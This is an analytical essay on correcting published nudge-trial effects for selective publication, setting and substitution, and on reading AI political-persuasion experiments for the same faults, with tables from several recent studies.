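In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) looked for such mistakes in the papers with the largest effects. The top three effects came from one study in a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee read messages to shoppers who were about to buy bananas. Telling them that organic bananas cost no more than the others apparently raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. But the comparison was with the previous week's sales, not with a randomly assigned control group. The fourth-largest effect came from a researcher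 whom Cornell University had found guilty of misconduct, including data falsification. The seventh came from a study that combined a nudge in school cafeterias with a professional chef. The estimate also didn't account for a difference of nearly 22 points between the schools before the experiment, and correcting for that would reduce the effect from 27 points to 5.

Without the banana paper, the journal average falls from 8.7 points to 6.4, still more than four times the government average. That one paper accounted for nearly a third of the original gap between the two. DellaVigna and Linos responded by checking the 37 largest of the 74 effects, found only one more study that might merit exclusion, and accepted the revised average. The estimate that selection explains about 70% of the gap includes the banana paper, so it may attribute to missing trials some of the gap that bad data caused.

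### The dispute over the wider literature

In January 2022, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis, which led to a sharper disagreement. It covered nudges on food, health, money, the environment and other subjects. *How effective is nudging? #2* gives the original result as 0.45 standard deviations, from 455 effects in 214 publications. A correction reduced it to 0.43, from 447 effects in 212 publications. An effect of that size would raise a take-up rate of 17% to more than 30%.

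Mertens and colleagues tested for selective publication and judged it moderate. Their sensitivity analysis showed that the average effect could be as low as 0.08 if selection was severe. They argued that the data only partly supported severe selection, and they mostly used uncorrected figures.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined many models of selective publication and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some models estimate how likely results are to be published, and others use the link between effect size and imprecision. They ran the analysis on all the results and again on only the most precise result from each study. The figures are in standard deviations.

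| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (including defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (including reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of their letter is stronger than these numbers justify. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For all results together it was close to 1, so the data favoured neither a zero nor a nonzero average effect. The most precise results alone favoured a nonzero average by about 3 to 1. For information nudges, the data favoured a zero average, by 34 to 1 with all results and 11 to 1 with the most precise ones. Maier and colleagues also found that true effects varied within almost every category, so some nudges might work even where the average was zero. In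 another letter to the same journal, Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and also got an average of about zero.

In *Meaningless Means #1*, the Data Colada bloggers Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) reject both the original average and the corrected ones, arguing that the studies are too different to average. The largest food effect, at 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when it served bigger portions. One of that study's researchers told the bloggers that it involved no nudge. The largest reminder effect comes from 20 white teenagers who got text messages about bedtime, although the messages had no significant effect on the full group of 46. The bloggers also find an average of zero implausible, because either defaults and larger portions would have to do nothing or other nudges would have to backfire strongly enough to cancel them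 out. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation between studies is an important issue.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traced the near-zero averages to both corrections' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the measured effects are positive, with many near zero and a long tail of large ones, which looks like the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. The models therefore imply that the left half exists but researchers did not publish it. But the same data would appear if nearly all nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, so the published results alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

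The nudge units' results are complete, so they can help show how many negative results are missing from journals. If true effects were spread evenly around zero, about half of the government nudges should have had negative measured effects. Only 19% did, and most of those effects were small enough to be chance. In the journal sample, the share was 8%. Journals are therefore probably missing some negative results, but far fewer than an even spread around zero would imply. The government nudges are a narrower set than the one Mertens and colleagues collected, so this evidence applies more to messages than to cafeterias.

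The preferred summary in Replication Index is instead an average of 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.60) among positive results, after correcting for selection. That figure is of little use for a forecast, because leaving out the failures raises the average and nobody knows in advance whether a new nudge will have a positive effect.

Maier and colleagues' corrected average for all nudges is close to the truth for government messages, since the nudge units' average of 1.4 points is also equivalent to about 0.04 standard deviations. "No evidence" and "a small positive effect" can therefore describe the same average. The published studies are too distorted for researchers to distinguish 0.04 from zero, but they can do so with the nudge units' trials, which include 23.6 million people and have no missing results.

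Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change climate-related behaviour without payment, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. Environmental nudges had by far the largest average effect in DellaVigna and Linos's journal sample, at 23 percentage points, but that average came from only three papers, including the banana study.

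### Carrying the correction to other experiments

The journal average of 8.7 is about six times the nudge units' 1.4, but that ratio reflects differences in the nudges, the people and the settings as well as selective publication. Selective publication alone inflated the journal average by a factor of about 2.2, or 2.7 by the working paper's estimate. A forecaster who divides a published effect by six and then makes a separate allowance for a different setting would count the setting twice.

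The factor of 2.2 is specific to a literature of small trials and mostly small effects. For an experiment on AI persuasion, the forecaster should first compare the reported effect with its standard error. If the field rarely publishes null results, an effect of two standard errors could be several times too large. Selection for significance would barely change an effect of ten standard errors, because little of it can be due to luck. That effect may still shrink when the people, the setting or the outcome changes.

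## Correcting for people and setting: why a nudge does less elsewhere

Selective publication accounts for about 70% of the gap between the average effect in journals, 8.7 percentage points, and the average in the nudge units' trials, 1.4. Part of the gap would remain even if researchers had published every trial, because the nudge units reached different people in different ways. A forecaster who applies a trial's result somewhere new also has to allow for differences in who is reached and how.

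### In-person contact and institutional limits

Academic researchers often had someone talk to people in person, whereas the nudge units nearly always wrote to them. The table shows how common the main media were in the trials DellaVigna and Linos compared, with average effects in percentage points.

| Medium | Share of journal nudges | Average effect | Share of nudge-unit nudges | Average effect |
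|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 28% | 14.8 | 1% | 3.1 |
| Email | 12% | 3.8 | 40% | 1.1 |
| Letter | 16% | 1.7 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Postcard | 7% | 10.5 | 22% | 0.8 |

Without the in-person nudges, the journal average would fall from 8.7 points to about 6.2. The in-person average of 14.8 points comes from only five trials and probably includes the flawed banana study, so it is likely too high. Letters, the medium closest to most government work, had no larger effect in the journal trials than in the nudge units' trials, although only four journal trials used them.

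The nudge units also had less freedom over what to test. When rating how close their final design was to their ideal one on a scale from 1 to 5, their staff gave an average of 3.0 and academic researchers gave 4.0. Part of the units' job was to improve messages that agencies already sent, and 59% of their nudges simplified the message or made information clearer, compared with 5% in the journals. Only 6% changed the choice itself, for example by making people actively pick an option, compared with 20% in the journals. These nudges had the largest average effect of any technique the units used, at 7.0 points.

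A lack of academic expertise does not explain the smaller effects. University faculty led or advised on 24 of the federal unit's trials, and the average effect in these was 1.0 point, the same as in the unit's other trials.

In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos adjusted for the medium, the technique, the policy area and a few other features of the nudges, and the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 2.3. These features seem to explain about two-thirds of the gap, and selective publication seems to explain about 70%. The two shares overlap because in-person trials also tend to be small, and selection inflates the results of small trials most. DellaVigna and Linos also warn against reading the adjustment as cause and effect. For example, an agency can send letters only to people whose addresses it has, and those people may differ from those it can email.

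### People who were already likely to act

Most nudges remove a small obstacle, such as forgetting a deadline or not knowing which form to use. That helps people who already mean to act, but does little for people who don't want to. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explains why effects vary so much. It drew on 123 randomised trials, 65 run by academics and 58 by a government agency, which covered more than 20 million people in total. It used take-up in the control group as a measure of baseline motivation, meaning how inclined people were to act without the nudge.

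The effects of nudges grew as take-up in the control group rose from near zero to about 30%, then levelled off and declined at higher rates. Nudges had the least effect where almost nobody or almost everybody would have acted without one.

Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. Suppose a reminder raises take-up from 30% to 35%. The odds of acting (the share who act divided by the share who do not) rise by a factor of 1.26. If the reminder multiplied the odds by 1.26 everywhere, its effect in percentage points would depend heavily on the starting rate.

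| Take-up without the reminder | Take-up with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 35.0% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 91.9% | 1.9 |

A forecaster can use this calculation to move a result from one population to another. DellaVigna and Linos found that effects measured in odds were larger where take-up was low, so it may underestimate effects there. The calculation also shows that a small gain in a low-take-up group doesn't prove weak motivation. Take-up can be low because people object to the programme or because they have never heard of it. In a July 2025 revision, Saccardo and colleagues replaced "baseline motivation" with "baseline propensity", which fits the measure better.

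Their evidence on individuals comes from two trials at UCLA Health, a large healthcare provider in California, between February and April 2021. All the patients had already been invited to get a COVID-19 vaccine there. In the first trial, with 187,134 patients, some got a text reminder with a link for booking an appointment and others got none. The second trial did the same with 149,720 patients who had still not booked or been vaccinated eight days after the first reminder. The first reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health within four weeks by 2.8 percentage points, and the second by only 0.8.

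Both reminders also worked better for patients who had gotten a flu shot in either of the previous two seasons. Patients in counties that voted Republican in 2020 responded little or not at all. Flu shots and county votes both predict whether people intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine, though neither measures motivation directly. Every patient had received an invitation, so reluctance is a more likely explanation for the weaker responses here than ignorance.

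### Moving an action instead of adding one

When a clinic texts its patients, more of them may come in for a vaccine. Some would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy, and others would have come to the clinic a month later. Saccardo and colleagues call these shifts substitution. A researcher who counts only the clinic's vaccinations in the first few weeks will mistake substitution for an increase in vaccination.

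Saccardo and colleagues could measure this because they also had California's statewide vaccination records. The table applies their estimates for the first reminder to 1,000 patients. The figures for other providers come from subtraction.

| Vaccinated, per 1,000 patients | No reminder | Reminder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After four weeks:** at UCLA Health | 106 | 134 | +28 |
| At other providers in California | 196 | 178 | −18 |
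| Anywhere in California | 302 | 312 | +10 |
| **After eight weeks:** at UCLA Health | 134 | 162 | +28 |
| At other providers in California | 254 | 231 | −23 |
| Anywhere in California | 388 | 393 | +5 |

After four weeks, UCLA Health had vaccinated 28 more patients, but 18 of them would have got the vaccine elsewhere. After eight weeks, the statewide gain had fallen to five, which could be due to chance. The reminder mostly changed where and when people got vaccinated. Earlier vaccination was still valuable in early 2021. A provider that wants to fill its own appointments can reasonably count all 28, but a forecast of total vaccinations should use the statewide gain of five.

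Across the 123 trials, effects were 4.1 points larger when researchers could have missed people doing the same thing another way, such as donating online instead of by post, and 6.9 points larger when they measured the outcome within a week. These figures compare different nudges, so they are weaker evidence than the vaccination trials. However, Saccardo and colleagues found no sign of substitution in a later trial of booster reminders with 314,824 patients, in which UCLA Health directed people to the pharmacy chain CVS. They suggest that CVS was already the main provider, so there were few people to divert from other providers.

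Two compatible results can look contradictory when the trials differ in population and outcome. In Rhode Island, other researchers sent similar vaccine reminders to people who were still unvaccinated a month or two after every adult had become eligible, and found no effect on vaccinations statewide. Only 2% of people who got no reminder were vaccinated during that study. The comparable Californian result is the gain of 1.0 percentage point from 30.2%. The same change in the odds would raise a 2% rate by only about 0.1 points, so finding no measurable effect in Rhode Island is roughly what we would expect from the Californian trial.

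The same differences help explain why academics reported larger effects than governments. In the 123 trials, control take-up averaged 14 percentage points higher in academic studies. Academic studies were also more likely to use an outcome that could miss substitution and more likely to measure it within a week, by 29 points in each case. Adjusting for these differences cut the gap in reported effects from 5.7 points to 3.0. The adjustment still narrowed the gap when Saccardo and colleagues also corrected for selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos had found little difference in timing, with an average follow-up of 69 days in the journals and 60 in the nudge units. But averages like these can hide many very short studies, and the later sample has more than twice as many academic trials.

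### How much effects vary

Even a forecaster who knows the medium, the people and the outcome will often be wrong. In their review *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict whether a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire in a new setting. After correcting for selective publication, they estimate an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations and expect 95% of effects to lie between −0.92 and 1.08. They compare this to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average, but could add 108 minutes for one person and take away 92 from another.

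That range is too wide for government messages. If take-up were 17% without a nudge, the range would put take-up with one anywhere from under 4% to more than half. Half of the nudge units' results fell between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points, and few were clearly negative. The range is also symmetrical around its average, which suggests it rests on the same bell-curve assumption Replication Index criticised. Szaszi and colleagues' individual examples are more convincing, and several involve nudges with a strong record.

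Defaults are the best known of these. Researchers repeated one default experiment with 11 groups of participants. The default had a significant effect in ten of them, but the size of the effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. In another study, people who received a prearranged colonoscopy appointment were 22% less likely to attend than people who had to arrange their own.

Home energy reports, which tell households how much power their neighbours use, show how the choice of early sites can mislead. In the first trials, which covered more than 580,000 households, consumption fell by 2%. A later analysis of 111 trials with 8.6 million households showed that the early results had overestimated the effect. The first households were richer and more environmentally minded, and they lived in larger houses, so they had more consumption to cut. Small samples did not cause the error.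 A narrow confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the people in the trial, so a forecast for other people needs a wider one.

Szaszi and colleagues group the factors behind this variation into the people, the design of the nudge, the outcome, the setting and how researchers analyse the data. These factors also interact. For example, a reminder's timing may matter only for busy people. Eight factors can combine in 247 ways, and no single trial could test them all. Society changes too, so a factor that was irrelevant ten years ago may matter now.

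They recommend that researchers decide in advance which factors might change the effect, recruit people who differ on them, and deliberately vary the wording and setting. Reports should also state which factors nobody tested. Until there are better theories, they see "no strong substitute for testing interventions in new contexts" before a large rollout. A forecaster who cannot run such a test should at least prefer results from several sites to a result from one.

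### Whether anyone keeps using the nudge

A trial measures a message's effect when it is sent, but the effect on a population over several years also depends on whether the organisation keeps sending it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) contacted 30 US cities that had run 73 trials with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The cities had helped design the messages, cleared them with their lawyers and received the results. They later adopted a tested nudge from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

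Good results made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. Cities adopted 30% of the nudges with a significant positive effect and 25% of those with a zero or negative one. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, but that difference could be due to chance. Keeping the staff member who had worked on the trial may have helped. Cities adopted 33% of nudges where that person was still there and 19% where they had left.

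Whether a city adopted a nudge depended most on whether it had already been sending some version of the message. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, and in 6 of 52 (12%) when the message was new. Forecasters had expected these rates to differ by 11 percentage points, not 55. The nudges that cities dropped included two with effects of more than 20 percentage points.

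DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, so changing the text is easy, but a new letter requires someone to set up a routine. Printing and postage do not explain the pattern, because it was the same for online messages. The researchers estimate that adopting every effective nudge would have improved the targeted outcomes by 2.7 points on average, compared with the 0.9 points the cities achieved.

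### Questions to ask of a new trial

A forecaster can ask whether each of these causes applies. The first three overlap, because academic trials often combined personal contact, willing participants and a quick, narrow outcome. Applying a full discount for each would make the predicted effect too small.

- **How did the message reach people?** If the trial used personal contact and the real programme will use email, start from email results instead. The nudge units' emails averaged 1.1 points.
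- **How many people acted without it, and why did the others not act?** Convert the effect through the odds if take-up will start from a different level. Reduce it further if the new population has heard the request before and ignored it.
- **What could the researchers have failed to count?** If they measured one provider, one payment channel or one week, treat the result as an upper limit on the total change.
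- **Who chose the sites, and how many were there?** A single enthusiastic partner calls for a lower estimate and a wider range, however many people took part.
- **Will the organisation keep sending it?** Suppose a trial finds a gain of 2 points. At the cities' adoption rates, the average lasting gain would be about 1.3 points for a change to an existing message and 0.2 points for a new one.

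## Reading AI persuasion experiments for the same faults

Small samples and unpublished null results caused most of the exaggeration in academic nudge trials. The main experiments on AI persuasion are much larger, and most of their effects are too large to be due to chance. But nearly all of these experiments measure opinions rather than actions, usually minutes after a conversation that researchers paid people to have.

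### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain on 707 political issues. People talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns, while the control groups had no persuasive conversation. The manuscript reports 76,977 participants, but a summary of the published article, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357. The larger number may count some people more than once. Either sample is far larger than that of a typical nudge trial.

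The average shift was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. These averages include some very small models, so they probably understate the shift a leading model could produce. The researchers also estimated how much different changes to the chatbot added to its effect.

| Change | Shift without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
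| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, company models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with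 the older GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no clear difference.

Personal information added at most 1 point however it was used, much less than fears about targeted propaganda would suggest. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States.

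Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Telling the chatbot to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

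The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect using another, so that luck would not inflate the figure. A forecaster can therefore use 15.9 points as the effect a determined persuader would have with these models on people who agree to talk.

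### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions of candidates seem harder to change than opinions of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, described in Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

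Those voters initially opposed the chatbot's position, so the closest British comparison is the 15.2-point effect among people who disagreed at the start. The American effect is about a quarter of that. The type of opinion may not explain the whole gap, because the country, the models and the length of the conversation also differed. Even so, a forecast about votes should start from experiments on candidates.

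Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with political advertisements only indirectly, using results from older experiments on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made the comparison within one experiment. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On immigration, some people talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against raising it to $15 an hour.

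The researchers recoded the answers as yes or no, so the table shows effects on the share of people who took the persuader's side, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Human advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average of the four chatbots | 20.3 | 13.6 |

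The immigration result is more reliable than the minimum-wage result. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its estimated effect from an earlier experiment. Adjusting that estimate to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9, a surprisingly large change given that the two groups differed only slightly.

Better models are a likely reason for the chatbots' lead, because the same group's earlier experiments found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But participants also spent more time with the chatbots, which wrote a median of 614 words per conversation. That takes two or three minutes to read, and participants typed replies as well.

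Chen, Kalla and Le also reused Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to rely on facts and evidence. This time it made no difference on average, though it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, gave a similar ranking, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. A forecaster can therefore expect a capable chatbot to be persuasive, but shouldn't assume that a technique that helps one model will help another.

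### Contests with human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after the conversation. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

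The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, debaters and canvassers. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

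| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

A campaign that replaces skilled human persuaders with AI would therefore gain about 5 or 6 points per conversation, while one that uses AI for conversations it could not previously afford would gain about 13. As with tax letters, the gain depends on what the new message replaces.

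The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

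The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited its speed and the length of its replies. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. With them, it wrote about 55 words per reply in about 92 seconds, much like a debater, and made about 12 claims. The difference between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

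The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply, rather than from skill with words. The researchers changed speed and length together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Either way, the advantage depends on people reading a lot of text. In a typical six-turn conversation, the faster AI wrote nearly 1,800 words. Paid participants may read them all, but many other people would probably stop much sooner.

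The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants had earned they gave to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The share of people who gave anything is more useful for a comparison with nudges, because the nudge-unit trials also measured the share who acted. The AI's lead on that measure was 6.0 percentage points. Donors gave real money, but the sum was small, the researchers had supplied it, and the chance to give came immediately after the conversation.

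The humans were also at some disadvantage. The rules barred them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, and canvassers usually speak to people rather than write to them. The results apply to text conversations between strangers, so they don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on a doorstep or a friend.

### The pooled evidence

An earlier meta-analysis appears to contradict the contests' results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Across 12 effects from 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

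That average compares AI with people, so it doesn't show that AI has no effect, since they could both be persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which the meta-analysis includes, reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes, even on polarised policies.

The meta-analysis is also out of date. Hölbling and colleagues stopped their search in May 2025, and five of the 12 effects come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven come from single messages rather than conversations. Nearly half the participants were in the earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which AI had no advantage. The 2026 contests are better evidence for current models in conversation.

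Earlier research had reached a similar average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. They found that AI and humans influenced attitudes and behaviour equally well, but that AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

Hölbling and colleagues also checked for selective publication, with mixed results. Egger's test, which resembles the slope test that DellaVigna and Linos used on nudges, showed that the smaller studies gave systematically different results from the larger ones (*p* = 0.018). Another method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the average. Its estimate was zero, and Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of bias was low.

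That conclusion is too confident for 12 effects from very different experiments. Small studies might differ from large ones because researchers left some unpublished, or because the small ones used different models and formats. It is also unclear whether missing null results would bias this average for or against the AI, because a journal might be as interested in an AI that loses to humans as in one that wins.

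A newer review, the *AI Trials Observatory*, covers how AI changes the accuracy of people's beliefs. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released the first version in November 2026 and plan to keep updating it. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. This is somewhat more than the 0.36 they found when a chatbot argued openly about basic income. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for a persuader because the facts mostly support the chatbot's argument, so 0.45 is probably too high a starting estimate for the effect on a political opinion on which informed people disagree.

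### How much selective publication could matter

The table lists the main AI results divided by their standard errors, to show how far selection could have inflated them. The first row uses the medians for nudges in academic journals. Effects are in percentage points, points on a 100-point scale or, for donations, pence.

| Result | Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
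| Typical journal nudge | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Four chatbots on immigration | 20.3 | 0.9 | 23 |
| Four chatbots on the minimum wage | 13.6 | 0.7 | 19 |
| AI's lead over ordinary participants | 8.2 | 0.8 | 11 |
| AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 14.7 | 1.7 | 8 |
| AI's lead over champion debaters | 4.6 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Gain from personal information | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Sample size is only part of the reason, because the effects are also large. Suppose a conversation truly moves opinion by 9.4 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 484 people in each group, the median for nudges published in journals, the standard error is 1.6 points. Nearly every such trial would have a significant result, so publishing only the significant ones would leave the average at 9.4. With 100 people per group the published average would be 10.9, and with 50 it would be 13.7, so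 forecasters should still be wary of striking results from small AI trials.

Large effects can still reflect other kinds of selection, such as testing several topics and publishing only the one that worked, or measuring several outcomes and emphasising the best. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data, makes selective emphasis on outcomes easier to detect. The three British experiments, the contests with human persuaders and Bai and colleagues' experiments were all preregistered. But preregistration does not oblige anyone to publish, and it doesn't cover analyses that researchers add later, such as Velez and colleagues' conversion of their results into a ballot.

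Some evidence suggests that null results do get published in this field. Argyle and colleagues reported no clear benefit from tailoring, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues reported no advantage for AI over human persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, state that their two experiments on warnings are the only ones their team has run. However, nobody has a complete record of AI persuasion experiments like the one DellaVigna and Linos had for the nudge units, so the amount of missing evidence is unknown.

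The experiments are also not fully independent, because some of them share researchers. David Rand worked on the British experiments, the election experiments and the study of warnings. Joshua Kalla worked on both comparisons with human messages and on the basic-income experiment. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but a flaw in those methods could affect several papers at once.

Selective publication will matter more as researchers move from studying paid conversations to studying everyday ones. Velez and colleagues found an effect in everyday chats that was only 1.9 standard errors from zero. If researchers run many such trials and publish mainly the statistically significant ones, the average published effect will be too high, as it was for nudges.

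### Where the AI trials are likely to mislead

The table compares the AI trials with the nudge trials in academic journals, fault by fault.

| Possible fault | Nudge trials in journals | Large AI persuasion trials | Risk of overstating AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Median of 484 people per treatment group | Thousands to tens of thousands of people per paper | Low |
| Preregistration | One significant nudge among several could be enough for a paper | Common for the main analyses, but not for all later additions | Low |
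| Selective publication | Raised the average effect about 2.2 times | Main effects of 6 to 23 standard errors, but no complete record of trials | Low for main effects, higher for small differences |
| Type of outcome | Actions, such as enrolling or paying | Mostly ratings of agreement, with a few small actions | High if the forecast is about actions |
| Who takes part | Often willing participants | Online panel members who chose to take part, many of them repeatedly | Moderate |
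| Paid attention | Often personal contact, but people could usually ignore the nudge | Researchers paid people to have the conversation | High |
| Persistence | Average follow-up of 69 days | Usually minutes, with a few follow-ups after one to ten months | High if the outcome is months away |

Most of these experiments recruit from online panels, whose members regularly answer surveys for money. In the three opinion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, or about four each. The AI's lead already appeared in people's first session. It was also significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, but no subgroup can represent people who would refuse to take part.

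Velez and colleagues tested open arguments about basic income on an online panel and, separately, on registered voters recruited by email, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups. On the panel, one model moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and another by 0.82. Among the voters, the effect was 0.36. We can't attribute the whole gap to the panel, because the experiments differed in other ways and the voters were also paid volunteers. Still, a forecaster who has only panel results should expect an effect perhaps a third to a half smaller among voters.

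What people know about AI may also affect how much it persuades them. Orchinik and Rand gave some of their 3,208 participants a short warning about AI persuasion, and it reduced the chatbot's effect by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). If such warnings become common, experiments on people who have not seen one will overstate the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research suggesting that merely labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive.

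Participants in the British experiments could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging, though it only describes people who had already accepted payment to start one. The average effect therefore leaves out nearly everyone who would have ignored the message, whereas a nudge-unit result includes them.

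**Type of outcome.** Participants give up nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 50, and they may guess which answer the researchers hope to see. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that their effects cannot just be politeness, because some of the change remained months later. This is convincing for the part that lasted, but it does not show how much of the rest was a real change of mind that faded. The donation result is stronger evidence that a conversation can affect behaviour, at least for a few minutes, but a change in opinion is still a poor guide to the size of a change in behaviour.

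**Persistence.** In the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people rated the same positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift after four and a half months.

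The two follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months. The experiments used different models and issues, so this is only a rough pattern. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but neither follow-up tested this.

Fading matters more for opinions than for many nudges. Someone who gets a vaccine because of a reminder stays vaccinated after forgetting it, but a change of mind about a candidate in January affects the vote only if it lasts until election day.

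### Why a sixfold discount is the wrong correction

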